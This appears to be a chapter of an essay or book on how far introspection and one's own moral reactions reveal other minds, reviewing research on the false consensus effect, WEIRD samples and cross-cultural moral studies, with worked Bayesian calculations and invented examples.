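Hurlburt's beeper is designed to collect reports of what people were experiencing. The evidence is much less favorable to their reports of why they did something. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected this evidence in their 1977 paper *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the experimenters suggested it.

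No shopper could have found this effect through introspection, because it appeared only when the experimenters compared many shoppers. Each may have reported correctly that the stockings she preferred felt finer to her, and any mistake she made was about why she preferred them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain their own behaviour usually rely on common beliefs about what causes behaviour. In several experiments, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same causes as the participants and made the same mistakes.

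They accepted that a person knows what he is attending to and sensing, and knows more than an observer about his emotions and plans. Their experiments also don't show that people are always wrong about causes. A man who says he ran because a bull was chasing him is right. But an onlooker could have said the same, so his being right is no evidence that he found the cause by introspection.

People can make a similar error about their moral opinions. In 2012 Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people to mark on a paper survey how far they agreed with various moral statements. One was, roughly, that governments ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of e-mail. When people turned the page, a hidden strip of paper came away and left some statements reversed, so someone who had agreed with forbidding surveillance now seemed to have agreed with permitting it. The experimenters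 then asked people to explain their answers. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

Some participants may have been too embarrassed to object, or may have had no firm opinion. The reasons they gave might have been good, but they could not have been the reasons for the original answers, which were the opposite. The people who gave these reasons usually showed no sign of knowing this.

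### Claims about conscience and benevolence

When Martin says he felt a pang on hearing his friend cough, he reports an experience, and on the evidence he has a fair chance of being right, especially if he says so soon afterwards and doesn't try to measure the pang. When he says he stayed all week *because* he wanted his friend to get well, he makes a claim about causes. He may have had that wish but stayed for another reason, just as the shopper may have felt the fine nylon but chosen by position. Ruth's claim that she stayed to avoid guilt is also about causes. People tend to trust unflattering confessions like hers, but she is no better able to tell what caused her to stay than Martin is in his own case. "I am a benevolent person" describes a disposition, which is even further from experience.

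People's reports about their own conscience are likewise more accurate on some points than on others. They can probably tell that they disapprove of something now, but the survey suggests they are less able to tell why, or even to remember which side they took. For the reason Reid gave, they cannot learn by introspection whether their disapproval comes from nature or from their upbringing.

Butler's way of questioning himself does fairly well by this standard. If Ruth actually hears that a stranger has nursed her friend back to health, she still has to infer her motive from her gladness, but gladness is the kind of thing people report best. Only imagining the news would require her to predict her feeling, which is probably less reliable.

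Suppose Martin and Ruth had each worn Hurlburt's beeper during the week of nursing. At six beeps a day, each would have 42 moments to describe. If Ruth found that she was listening to her friend's breathing in ten of them and thinking about her own reputation in none, she would have good reason to doubt her theory of herself. But to learn what kept her at the bedside, somebody would have to change the circumstances, perhaps by offering her an excuse to leave that nobody could blame her for taking, and see whether she stayed.

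## How much one mind shows about others

Even if Martin's report about himself is accurate, and he does care about his friend for the friend's own sake, the argument from one's own mind still needs its third step, the inference from him to other people. People make this inference all the time, often without noticing. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, trace the research on it to a 1931 survey in which students who admitted more cheating also expected more cheating from others.

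### The sandwich board

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board and to count the people who commented on it. The board read "Eat at Joe's" for half the students and "Repent" for the other half. Anyone could refuse and still get credit for taking part. Each student decided privately whether to wear the board, then estimated how many others would agree to wear it.

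| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both | 60% | 62% | 33% |

Students who agreed to wear a sign thought that most people would agree, and those who refused thought that most would refuse. Ross and colleagues define the false consensus effect by this difference between the two groups, so people can show the effect without thinking they are in the majority. A man who walks a tightrope between skyscrapers knows that few people would join him, but he probably thinks it less odd than other people do. The effect also doesn't require everyone to overestimate how many people would choose as they did. The students who agreed to wear "Eat at Joe's" underestimated how many others would agree. With the results for both signs combined, the willing students' estimates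 were nearly right, while the refusers' were far off.

The students also judged the characters of two people, one said to have agreed and the other to have refused. Students who had refused drew much stronger conclusions about the person who agreed than about the one who refused, while students who had agreed drew about equally strong conclusions about both. Martin and Ruth may similarly each take their own reaction for the ordinary human one and look to the other's character to explain the difference.

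In another of the studies, 80 students described themselves on 34 points and estimated how many college students were like them. Shy students thought that 46 per cent of students were shy, and the others thought 36 per cent. Students who fit a description gave a higher estimate than those who didn't on 32 of the 34 points, though on half of them the difference was small enough to be chance. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári report in *False Consensus Effect* that a 1985 review of 115 tests found a moderate effect.

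Outside psychology, many people know a similar idea as the "typical mind fallacy". The essayist Scott Alexander popularised the name in *Generalizing From One Example* (2009) and credits it to his former professor David Berman, who illustrated it with the dispute about mental images that Galton's survey addressed. Alexander could hardly believe that people had once argued over whether such images were real, because he assumed everyone had them. LessWrong, the forum where he published the essay, defines the fallacy as treating other people's minds as exactly like your own. It also names an opposite error, the "atypical mind fallacy", which is believing that nobody else thinks as you do.

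It is fair to call Martin's reasoning a fallacy if he concludes that everyone is like him, but less obviously fair if he concludes only that people like him are probably more common than he would otherwise have thought.

### Dawes's reply

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that the second conclusion is good statistics. He restates the argument in *A message from psychologists to economists* (1999), using a bag of red and blue chips. Two people who don't know the mixture each draw a chip, one blue and one red, and Dawes says they should then give different estimates of the mixture. If one chip shouldn't change a person's estimate, a second shouldn't either, and by the same reasoning a person would learn nothing from a sample of 100,000.

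If a Stanford student heard what the previous student in the laboratory had chosen, she would rightly adjust her estimate of what other Stanford students would choose. Her own choice is evidence of the same kind. A critic may object that she is not a random draw from the student body, but Dawes asks why she should be any more or less informative about Stanford students than the previous student was.

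According to Krueger and Clement, if every mixture is equally likely at the start and k of the n chips drawn so far are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This estimate is 2/3 after one blue chip and 1/3 after one red chip. A student with no other information should therefore estimate that 67 per cent of students would wear the board if she would herself, and 33 per cent if she would not. Students' actual estimates averaged 62 and 33 per cent, so the most famous evidence for the false consensus effect is very close to what follows from Dawes's reasoning.

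Vanberg (2019) generalises the point in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*. Rational people's beliefs about others will correlate with their own behaviour whenever the relevant traits come from a common distribution that they do not know. They must not know it, because someone who already knows the mixture in the bag learns nothing about it from one more chip. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes a study of grocery shoppers, 42 per cent of whom had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69 per cent had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29. This gap is even wider than the one between 67 and 33, although most adults have had years to learn how often people buy detergent and so should have relied less on their own purchases.

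Dawes also cites evidence that projection makes people more accurate. He and Matthew Mulford asked students in Oregon to guess how most students at Berkeley had answered items from a personality questionnaire. The guesses were quite accurate when the Oregon students predicted that the majority had answered as they had, but had no accuracy when they predicted that the majority had answered differently.

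### When people give themselves too much weight

Krueger and Clement accept that one's own case is evidence about others, and ask whether people treat it like other evidence. In their first experiment, 122 students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements such as "I like poetry", then estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each. Some students first read a warning about the bias toward assuming that others share one's views, some saw the actual percentage after each estimate, and some had both. In every group, people who agreed with a statement still gave estimates about ten percentage points higher than people who disagreed.

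The students' estimates were not very accurate, and the little accuracy they had disappeared when the experimenters statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers. So the students were right to project their own answers onto others. But those who usually disagreed with the majority mistakenly projected just as much as those who usually agreed with it. Apparently the students could not tell how typical they were, and the least typical made the largest errors.

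The second experiment used the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly". Each of 97 students answered it and then saw the answer of another student, supposedly picked at random. By Dawes's reasoning, the stranger's answer was exactly as informative as the student's own. But a student's own answer shifted the final estimate by about 21 points, and the stranger's shifted it by less than 10.

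In the third, students read about the sandwich boards and then imagined meeting 20 participants, all of whom had agreed to wear one. Students who would have agreed estimated that 67 per cent of students would be willing, and those who would have refused estimated 52 per cent. If we add the student's own choice to the other 20, the formula gives 22/23 (96 per cent) for those who would have agreed and 21/23 (91 per cent) for those who would have refused. The two groups' estimates should have differed by about 4 points, but they differed by 15.

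Both groups' estimates were also much too low, so the students' larger mistake was to learn too little from the other 20 people. Some may have doubted that anyone would meet 20 students in a row willing to wear a board reading "Repent". But people were also slow to learn from chips, and three-quarters of them left their estimate at 50 per cent after drawing a single blue one. People seem to generalise much more readily from themselves than from one chip or one stranger. Dawes agrees that giving one's own response more weight than another person's is a real bias.

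Some of what looks like projection may have other causes. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013), in *False Consensus About False Consensus*, asked 104 people how common ten characteristics, such as smoking daily or believing in God, were in their own circle and in the United States. People with and without a characteristic gave different estimates for the country, and these differences closely matched the differences between their circles. A smoker who thinks smoking is common may therefore be generalising from his friends. Galesic and colleagues also found that the apparent projection could shrink or even reverse when they asked how many people lacked a characteristic instead of how many had it. Some of these comparisons rested on very few people. For instance, only about 19 of the 104 had been short of money for food, and they were spread over three versions of the question.

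People may also interpret the same question differently. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found larger false consensus effects for items that people could interpret in more ways. If someone asks how many people care about their friends, Martin may take caring to mean nursing a friend for a week, while Ruth may take it to mean sending a birthday card. They could then give different figures without disagreeing about what people are like.

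### The calculation from one case

Dawes's formula assumes that every possible share is equally likely beforehand. That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about a bag of chips, but everyone knows something about people. Nearly everyone can feel pain, for example, while people divide fairly evenly over whether they prefer mornings or evenings. How much Martin should infer about others from his concern for his friend depends on whether that concern is more like the ability to feel pain or more like a preference for mornings or evenings.

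We can include this in the calculation. Let p be the share of people who have some trait, and suppose Martin is a random draw from mankind. His *prior* is what he believes about p before he looks into himself. A convenient family of priors is Beta(a, a), where the number a represents what sort of trait he expects.

1. Before looking, Martin gives each possible share p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹. The weights are symmetrical, so his average estimate is one half.
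2. If the share is p, a random person has the trait with probability p. When Martin finds it in himself, he therefore multiplies each weight by p.
3. The new weights are proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵃ⁻¹, which is the distribution Beta(a + 1, a).
4. The average of Beta(b, c) is b/(b + c), so Martin's new estimate is (a + 1)/(2a + 1).

| a | What he expects of such traits | Estimate after finding it in himself |
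|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly everyone has them or nearly nobody does | 1.1/1.2 = 0.92 |
| 1 | Any share is equally likely | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 10 | People divide about evenly | 11/21 = 0.52 |

If a is 0.1, Martin starts out about 64 per cent sure that either fewer than 1 person in 100 or more than 99 have the trait. His own case practically rules out the first possibility, so his estimate rises sharply. If a is 10, he starts out more than 90 per cent sure that the share lies between 30 and 70 per cent, and his own case hardly changes his estimate.

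Two people can therefore trust Martin's introspection equally, reason from it equally well, and still disagree about how much it shows. Hobbes thought that everyone has the same passions but that their objects vary, which means a small *a* for fear and a large *a* for the fear of dogs. Reid thought that human minds differ from one another more than the members of any other species do, so he had reason to choose a larger *a*, except for the powers he believed everyone needs to survive. The argument that complex mechanisms must be shared supports a small *a* for the mechanism behind compassion, if there is one, but not for compassion's strength.

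Martin cannot find out which prior is right by introspection alone. All three gave him a one-half chance of having the trait, so finding it leaves each prior exactly as probable as before. He needs evidence from at least one other person. The chance that the next person differs from him is about 8 per cent if a is 0.1 and about 48 per cent if a is 10. So if he meets Ruth and believes her report that she differs from him, that difference is almost six times as likely under the second prior as under the first. His estimate of the share of people with the trait also returns to one half, because (a + 1)/(2a + 2) equals one half for every value of a.

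The calculation also assumes that Martin is a random draw, which is doubtful if he chose which trait to report. People write about the traits that strike them in themselves, and those may be the ones that set them apart. Combe wrote about concentrativeness because he thought he had an unusual amount of it. If someone reports the most peculiar thing about himself, that is little evidence that others share it.

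### What 300 people can show

Comparison can put a limit on the number of exceptions, whatever prior one starts with. Suppose that a share q of people lack the trait. The chance that a random person has it is 1 − q, and the chance that all of n random people have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that we cannot exclude at the usual 95 per cent level is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

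Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is almost exactly −q, so q is about 3/n. This approximation is poor with very few people, so the table uses the exact equation.

| People asked, all of whom have the trait | Upper limit on the share who lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to Martin if he assumes nothing about what sort of trait he has. He can rule out only that more than 95 people in 100 lack it. If 300 people all have the trait, the limit falls to 1 per cent. This is excellent evidence that the trait is typical, but it cannot establish a universal human nature, because up to 80 million of the world's 8 billion people could still lack it.

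If one of the 300 people lacks the trait, and that person's report is accurate, the universal claim is false. The claim about what is typical is hardly affected, because the upper limit rises only from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

### Why colleagues are not a sample

The rule of 3/n applies only to people chosen at random, and independently of one another, from the group being described. A philosopher who has discussed the matter with 300 colleagues can't use it to describe people in general, because philosophers choose their profession. Suppose that half of all people like to reason about duty from general principles, and that they are 19 times as likely as the rest to take up moral philosophy. Then only 1 moral philosopher in 20 will come from the other half, and a seminar of 20 will include nobody from that half about 36 per cent of the time. Asking more philosophers would give a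 better estimate of what philosophers are like, but it wouldn't make them representative of people in general.

His colleagues' answers are not independent either. They have read the same books and taught one another, and a student whose intuition differs from theirs may decide that he has misunderstood the question. Titchener's students found images in their thinking, as he did, but he had taught them how to introspect. If one teacher taught 300 people what to report, their agreement may add little to the teacher's own report.

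Even among people whose jobs involve knowing what the public thinks, perceptions of public opinion seem to reflect their own views. Zubrod and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira that found this systematic pattern in people such as lobbyists and journalists. A random sample of a whole country would avoid most of these faults, but it would still cover only one country, and psychologists have drawn most of their samples from Western ones.

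### Projection between unlike minds

If people come in different kinds, Martin can learn most about his own kind from his own case, but it may mislead him about another kind. Dawes mentions a 1987 study in which Stephen Hoch asked people to predict how consumers would answer a survey. The consumers among them relied too little on their own answers. Business students' answers tended to be the opposite of the consumers', so a student who liked a product would have done better to take his liking as a sign that consumers did not.

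People project less when they notice such a boundary. In an earlier study by Krueger and Joanna Zeiger, students projected too much onto people in general and onto their own sex, but not onto the other sex. Differences between minds, however, are often invisible. Galton's friends who had no mental images did not know they needed to allow for a difference between themselves and others.

The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, has applied this thought to autism. Psychologists had often explained difficult conversations between autistic and non-autistic people by saying that autistic people are poor at working out what others think and feel. In *On the Ontological Status of Autism* (2012), Milton argued that both sides have this difficulty, which he called the "double empathy problem". Each side expects the other to react as it would, and each is often wrong. Only the autistic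 person gets a diagnosis for it, because the non-autistic majority sets the standard.

Some evidence supports the claim that non-autistic people also misread autistic people. In 2016 Elizabeth Sheppard and her colleagues filmed autistic and non-autistic people reacting to events such as hearing a joke or receiving a compliment. When the person filmed was autistic, non-autistic viewers generally found it harder to tell what had happened. Milton would expect this, but it could also be that autistic people's faces give fewer clues to anyone, including other autistic people.

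In 2020, Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested whether being alike helps people communicate, using a version of the game of whispers. A researcher told a story to the first of eight people, and each person retold it to the next. In some chains everyone was autistic, in some nobody was, and in the rest the two alternated. The all-autistic chains kept as much of the story as the all-non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost more of it. This was striking evidence for Milton, but the study had only 72 people in nine chains, three of each kind. The results within a chain are not independent, because each person can repeat only what the previous one passed on. One forgetful person near the start could therefore spoil a third of the results for that kind of chain.

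Crompton and a larger team repeated the experiment with 311 people and published the results in 2025. This time the mixed chains passed on the story about as well as the others. The new study is much stronger, so the loss in the original mixed chains was probably due to chance in a small sample. The new study also found no sign, as before, that autistic people were worse at passing on information, which still counts against the older view that the fault lies only with them.

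But retelling a story is an indirect test of empathy, because a person can repeat every detail of what a stranger said without knowing how the stranger felt about it. A more direct test would have autistic and non-autistic people guess what members of both groups were feeling, and check the guesses against what those people reported at the time. Milton's account predicts that each group would read its own members better. If autistic people were equally hard for both groups to read, Sheppard's result would need a different explanation.

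## What moral judgement has in common across societies

Psychologists who wanted to describe the human mind have mostly studied people like their own students. *The weirdest people in the world* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) cites a count of participants in studies in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007. Of these, 68 per cent came from the United States and 96 per cent from Western industrialised countries, which had 12 per cent of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67 per cent of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. A random American undergraduate was more than 4,000 times as likely to take part in a study as a random person from outside the West.

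Henrich and colleagues call this population WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialised, Rich and Democratic). Studying so few kinds of people does little harm if people everywhere respond alike, or if the people studied are near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues argue that psychologists usually assumed people respond alike, and that WEIRD people are often at one extreme of the range. They expect a full list of human similarities to be long, but think psychologists have studied too few peoples to know what belongs on it.

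### The Müller-Lyer illusion

Their best-known example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length end in pairs of short strokes. The line whose strokes spread outwards looks longer than the line whose strokes fold back like arrowheads. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when the arrowhead line was about a fifth longer. San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. Segall's team suggested that people learn to see the illusion by growing up in rooms with square corners.

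Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD*, argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Guppies see the illusion too, and it works with curves instead of straight strokes. Blindfolded people experience it when they trace raised lines with a finger. The most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India who had been blind from early infancy because of dense cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and researchers tested the children within hours of removing the eyepatch. In every version of the figure, every child saw the same line as longer that other people usually do. If they had been guessing, the chance of all nine choosing that line in any one version would have been 1 in 512. Some may have been able to tell light from dark before the operation, but they could not have learned anything about the corners of rooms.

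The original data also have faults. Segall's team left out people whose answers looked confused, in some groups more than half, and admitted that including everyone would have moved the Zulu closer to the Western groups. One experimenter said that after testing ten or twenty people he felt an urge to make the next one reconsider an unexpected answer. The illusion also is not reliably stronger among people who live with carpentry. The Bété of the Ivory Coast were among the people least affected by it, yet their houses, doors and windows were rectangular.

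So Segall's results are poor evidence that people in some societies don't see the illusion. But culture may still affect vision in other ways. *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, a preprint, used an image that contains both rectangles and circles. Among British and American viewers, 97 per cent saw only the rectangles or saw them first, while 96 per cent of Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia saw only the circles or saw them first. Because both percentages include people who eventually saw both shapes, the result does not show that most of the villagers cannot see the rectangles.

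### Sharing money with strangers

Results from the Ultimatum Game led economists to think they had found a universal sense of fairness. In the game, one player receives some money and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. Yet players in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40 to 50 per cent and often refuse offers below about 30 per cent.

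Researchers then took this and similar games to 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest, people made low offers and the other players accepted them. In the Dictator Game, where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza of Tanzania or the Tsimane of Bolivia. People offered more in societies that traded more in markets and had more followers of a world religion. In almost half the societies, some players also refused offers because they were too generous.

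A Tsimane man who gives little to an anonymous stranger may feed his cousins every week without being asked, so his low offer doesn't show that he is selfish. Henrich and colleagues suggest that the games measure rules for dealing with money and strangers, which developed along with markets and large communities. They also imagine scientists who had studied only the Tsimane. Such scientists would have seen no need to explain why people punish low offers, and would have been about as wrong about humanity as the economists who studied only students.

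The games have the advantage that players risk real money, but each game tests only one situation. To find out what a people praises and blames in ordinary life, researchers have to ask them or read what anthropologists wrote about them.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate*, tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation that arise wherever people live together. The theory predicts that people will everywhere consider seven kinds of conduct good:

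- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed goods
- respecting what others already possess

The researchers looked for these in ethnographies, which are anthropologists' descriptions of a people's way of life. They used more than 600 sources on 60 societies and recorded whether each passage presented the conduct as good or bad. In 961 of 962 cases, the passage presented it as good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly, because this showed that he was not afraid of others. His theft broke the rule about possession, but it displayed courage, which is also on the list.

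Curry's data support a weaker claim than his conclusion, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2019), that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The researchers found most of the seven values in most of the societies, but not all seven in every society. A gap in the record does not show whether a people held a value, because an anthropologist who wrote about farming and marriage may not have mentioned bravery.

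Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words connected with each of the seven. They again found most of the seven in most societies, in every region of the world, with minor differences by region and by how people get their food. They checked the method against the earlier hand coding. But counting words is better at finding the subjects ethnographers discussed than at finding what the people they described thought about them. For example, "brave" can appear in a passage about people who admire warriors or in one about people who think warriors are foolish.

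Both studies looked for seven kinds of conduct chosen in advance, so they could not discover others. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of this kind cover everything that non-Western peoples care about morally. It starts instead from traditional lists of acts that bring divine punishment. A people might regard eating a forbidden animal as worse than theft, for instance, and eating it would not obviously fit any of the seven kinds. Curry's findings are therefore good evidence that these seven values are widespread, but they do not show how much of any people's morality those values cover.

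The headings are also broad, like the useful and agreeable qualities in Hume's "A Dialogue". For example, "helping one's group" covers both digging a well for a neighbour and burning down another village.

### The same order at different levels

Researchers can ask people in every country about exactly the same act. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 70,000 people, in ten languages, to three dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In the first, a man diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and onto a side track, where it kills one. In the second, the side track loops back towards the five, who are saved only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In the third, the man pushes someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

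In all 42 countries, people found the first sacrifice the most acceptable and the third the least. The share of people who accepted each one varied a good deal between countries. Awad and colleagues think that basic processes of thought, rather than cultural norms, best explain the shared order.

Two invented countries show why the levels matter too.

| Share who accept the sacrifice | First country | Second country |
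|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 90% | 60% |
| Use the loop | 80% | 45% |
| Push the man | 60% | 30% |

People in both countries rank the three sacrifices in the same order of acceptability, but most people in the first country would accept all three, while most in the second would accept only one. A psychologist interested in how people think about harm would call the countries alike, but a legislator deciding whether to allow the second sacrifice would find that their majorities disagree.

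Awad and colleagues also found that people accepted sacrifices less often in countries where it is harder to form new relationships. One possible reason is that a person who says he would push a man to his death may seem untrustworthy, and losing friends is worse where it is hard to make new ones. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in a release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it is too early to conclude that difficulty forming relationships causes people to reject the sacrifices.

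Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, examined more closely what makes the third case seem worse by repeating earlier American experiments in 45 countries. They varied whether the man used his own muscles to cause the death and whether he needed the death for his plan or only foresaw it. In Western, Eastern and Southern countries alike, people objected more when he used his own muscles. In Western countries, using his muscles made more difference when his plan required the death. Whether this was also true in Eastern and Southern countries was unclear, because the result depended on which participants the researchers left out. They found no strong link between people's answers and how individualist or collectivist they were, a familiar contrast between West and East.

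### Accidents and blame

Most Western readers would probably blame a man for stealing a bag but hardly blame him for taking it by mistake. Many psychologists thought that people everywhere judge acts by their intentions. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones (one urban, one rural). They told people stories about someone who did a harmful or forbidden thing, varied whether he did it on purpose, and asked how bad it was.

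Intentions mattered much more in some societies than in others, and in some cases they made no difference. Medical Xpress (2016), a news site, reported that every society took intentions and circumstances into account, but that the two Western ones gave them the most weight. Both can be true if a society ignores intentions for one offence and considers them for another. A village might excuse a man who takes the wrong bag by mistake but not one who accidentally poisons the water supply, because he should have taken more care. Western law sometimes ignores intentions too. In many places, a shopkeeper who sells alcohol to a child commits an offence even if he believed the child was an adult.

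Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strong emphasis on intentions in large industrial societies may come from fairly recent cultural norms. In a reply, Cognition and Culture's *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* points out that taking intentions into account can be universal and still show itself in different ways. That is true, and it makes the universal claim harder to test. If the claim is only that people everywhere are able to consider intentions, a village that ignores them is no counterexample, because its people may have the ability without using it. Refuting the claim would require finding a people who never consider intentions when judging anything. Barrett's results do not come close to showing that, but they do refute the stronger claim that everyone gives intentions about the same weight. A moralist who notices that he excuses accidents and concludes that everyone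 does is relying on that stronger claim.

### Do philosophers' intuitions travel?

Philosophers often test a theory by imagining a case and noting their immediate reaction, which they call an intuition. If people from other backgrounds react differently, it is hard to see why the philosopher's reaction should count for more than theirs.

Knobe (2019), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Robust Across Demographic Differences*, argues that this worry is mostly unfounded. He cites 30 studies in which a surprising pattern of answers from one group also appeared in others. His best-known experiment shows this kind of pattern. In one version, a company chairman approves a plan to make money, knowing that it will also harm the environment but not caring. Most people say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the plan will help the environment instead, and he cares just as little,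 most people say that he did not help it intentionally. Nobody teaches children this distinction, so if it appears in very different countries, upbringing in one culture is unlikely to explain it.

Stich and Machery (2021), in *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, call Knobe's picture of the research "radically misleading". In *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Downes quotes a draft in which Stich and Machery list 90 studies, with more than 75,000 participants, that report differences between groups. Knobe replied that many of these studies compare people with different personalities, not people of different cultures, ages or sexes. In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, he adds that even studies that find group differences show a surprising amount of agreement.

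Both sides can be right about the same study. Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people in each of two countries about the chairman, and 70 per cent in one and 65 per cent in the other say that he harmed the environment intentionally. If the countries did not differ, a gap this large would appear only about 2 times in 100, so Stich and Machery could count the study as finding a difference. Knobe could point out that a clear majority gave the same answer in both countries. The argument therefore depends on how large each difference is and whether it changes the majority's answer, and counting studies, whether 30 or 90, cannot settle it.

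Knobe's argument gives a philosopher more reason to generalise from patterns in his intuitions than from individual verdicts. If he finds pushing a man worse than diverting a trolley, he can be fairly confident that people elsewhere will too, but he has less reason to assume that most people in every country would agree with him that diverting the trolley is permissible. Even if the averages for different countries are the same, people with different personalities may have different intuitions, as Martin and Ruth do, who could easily come from the same street. Knobe is right that this is not a difference between cultures, but it matters just as much to a philosopher who takes his own reaction as the standard, because he has only one personality.

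### Loyalty to a brother and fairness to a stranger

Like Hume's Athenian and Frenchman, people can admire the same things but rank them differently, and so choose differently when they can't have them all. Suppose that people in two fishing towns, Arden and Brook, admire both loyalty to relatives and fairness to everyone. An anthropologist who listened to what people praised would record both values in both towns.

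In each town, a man knows that his brother carelessly sank a neighbour's boat. The neighbour blames a hired stranger and wants to withhold his wages. If the man tells the truth, his brother will have to pay 10 coins, but if he keeps silent, the stranger will lose his wages.

In Arden, people give loyalty a weight of 3 and fairness a weight of 2. In Brook, they give loyalty a weight of 2 and fairness a weight of 3. A man in either society uses the same method to choose between a loss to his brother and a loss to a stranger. He multiplies his brother's loss by the weight of loyalty and the stranger's loss by the weight of fairness, then avoids the loss with the larger result.

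| What the stranger would lose | Arden: loyalty against fairness | Brook: loyalty against fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 coins | 30 against 10, so he keeps silent | 20 against 15, so he keeps silent |
| 12 coins | 30 against 24, so he keeps silent | 20 against 36, so he speaks |
| 20 coins | 30 against 40, so he speaks | 20 against 60, so he speaks |

When the stranger would lose 12 coins, people in Arden consider the man who keeps silent a good brother, while people in Brook consider him a liar. The towns agree about the other two cases. With these weights, they disagree only when the stranger's loss is between two-thirds of the brother's loss and one and a half times as much, here between about 7 and 15 coins. If the weights were 10 to 1 in Arden and 1 to 10 in Brook, they would disagree about every loss between 1 coin and 100. Shared values therefore guarantee agreement when one loss is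 much larger than the other, but how much larger it must be depends on how far the towns' priorities differ.

This is why people can read Curry's results as evidence of either unity or diversity. ProSocial World (2018) presents them as showing "a common core of universal moral principles" that could help people of different cultures understand one another. A sceptic can accept all 961 favourable cases and still say that moral disputes are mostly about conflicts between those principles. The study did not measure those conflicts, so the sceptic would need other evidence to show that priorities differ widely.

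There is some evidence that people also share priorities. In an earlier study summarised by Curry and colleagues, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated various antisocial offences. They broadly agreed about how far to tolerate each one, how severely to punish it, and how the offences ranked. The trolley experiments also concern priorities, since they weigh one life against several, and they found a shared order but different levels of acceptance. Another study in the same summary suggests that societies differ in which groups people are loyal to. Loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84.

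The people in Arden and Brook might also disagree about what fairness requires. One town may think a fair man pays strangers the same as anyone else, and the other that he pays people according to how many children they have to feed. The anthropologist would record "fairness" as a value in both towns. Researchers who want to know whether people share priorities therefore have to describe particular conflicts to them, as Awad's and Barrett's teams did, and not just ask which values they admire.

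### Who wrote the records

Outsiders wrote many ethnographies, which weakens them as evidence about what all peoples value. An anthropologist who thinks courage is a virtue may assume his hosts do too, and translate a word for "strong" or "dangerous" as "brave". If many of the writers went to similar universities, even hundreds of sources would not remove a prejudice they shared. Outsiders may also exaggerate how much peoples differ. A traveller who wants readers may dwell on whatever will shock them, and an anthropologist may make his reputation by finding a people unlike any other.

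Curry's result could come from an assumption, shared among the writers, that decent people everywhere admire courage and generosity, but it is too one-sided to come from careless translation by a few of them. Researchers could test this by comparing what outsiders wrote about a society with what its own members wrote. They can also question people directly, as Barrett's team did, although this still requires good translations and stories that make sense locally.

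Even if every ethnographer were a native, a sentence like "the people of this valley honour their elders" would often rest on conversations with a limited number of people, and the elders may have been the easiest to find. Young women who had to obey those elders might have described the custom differently. The sentence also hides individual differences. An anthropologist living among Martin and Ruth's neighbours might have written, correctly, that these people care for their sick friends, without learning why either Martin or Ruth did so. A study that finds agreement among 60 societies therefore hasn't shown that all their members agree. Gilligan's complaint about Kohlberg's boys applies here too, because a study can include many countries and still leave out the women in each.

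### How many independent cases?

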